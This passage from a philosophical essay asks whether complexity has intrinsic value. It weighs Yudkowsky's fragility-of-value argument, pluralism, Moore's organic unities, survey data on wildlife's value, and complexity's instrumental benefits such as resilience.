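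A realist can fairly reply that our knowledge of arithmetic is also in our brains, yet arithmetic is not about brains. Yudkowsky's essay therefore doesn't disprove objective value. It also doesn't show how fragile value is. Yudkowsky says that not every loss would be fatal, and a future with friendship and music but no sense of humour sounds poorer than ours but not worthless. His claim is most convincing for powerful agents that pursue a narrow goal without limit, as we would if we gave complexity absolute priority.

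### Complexity as one good among several

These difficulties don't show that complexity has no value, and most of them disappear if it is one good among several. A pluralist can regret the loss of an unread manuscript and still save the librarian first. She can condemn the killing of the copied woman because it cut her life short, and she can count the deer's pain as a reason to get rid of the parasite.

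Moore's principle of organic unities, on which a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, offers a way to combine complexity with consciousness. Say that a diver admires a coral reef. Let *a* be the value of the admiration by itself, *b* the value the reef would have if nobody ever saw it, and *c* the extra value of admiring something that really exists and causes the admiration. The whole is worth

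*a* + *b* + *c*

Moore thought that *b* was tiny or zero for beautiful things but that *c* was large. With scores of 4, 0 and 6, the diver's experience of the real reef is worth 10, while an equally vivid hallucination is worth only 4. Someone could say the same about complexity, so that a deep theorem or an old forest matters a great deal, but mainly because conscious beings can understand it, explore it or love it.

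Other writers use complexity only to rank things that already have value on other grounds. Owe and colleagues discuss Scott Davison, who argues that everything that exists may have some intrinsic value, and Freya Mathews, who argues the same for all matter. If everything had equal value, there would be no reason to prefer one state of the world to another, so Davison assigns more value to more complex objects, and Mathews to those that are more complex and interconnected. Such a ranking could give us a reason to save a bird before a stone, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a bird against a child's happiness.

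Sidgwick would have objected that pluralism gives us no determinate way to weigh one good against another, an argument he used for valuing pleasure alone. Moore answered that philosophers should not seek unity and system "at the expense of truth". People can weigh unlike things without a formula, as a family does when it chooses between a house with a garden and one near the grandparents. They sometimes choose badly, but a formula that left out something they value would not help them choose better. Nobody can measure the logical depth of a forest, so an ethics based only on complexity is hardly more precise in practice than pluralism.

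Many people seem to be pluralists. In surveys that Owe and colleagues cite, about four in five American adults said that wildlife has intrinsic value. In a Swedish survey, only 4 per cent said that animal welfare has none, and about half said it has as much as human welfare. These figures suggest that a government can protect forests and whales for their own sake because its citizens care about them, without first persuading anyone that complexity comes before human happiness. The figures can't prove that anything is objectively good.

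### Complexity as a means

People who doubt that complexity has intrinsic value can still have good reasons to protect it. It improves human lives, since a city with many trades and kinds of food has something for nearly everyone. It is also a source of knowledge, since biologists can learn from a rare frog only while the species survives.

The third benefit is resilience, the ability to recover from shocks. Many poor families in Ireland in the 1840s depended on a single variety of potato, and when a disease attacked it they had little else to eat. More varied crops would have saved many lives. Owe and colleagues similarly point out that people need a range of tools to do complicated jobs.

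These reasons have limits. Variety protects a farm, but a system with many parts that all depend on one another may be easier to break. Some complex things may never be useful to anyone. Owe and colleagues note that philosophers who examined the arguments for the intrinsic value of biodiversity found them weak, so the case for protecting an obscure beetle may rest largely on the chance that it will matter to someone. That chance is usually enough reason to reroute a road, but not to close a hospital.
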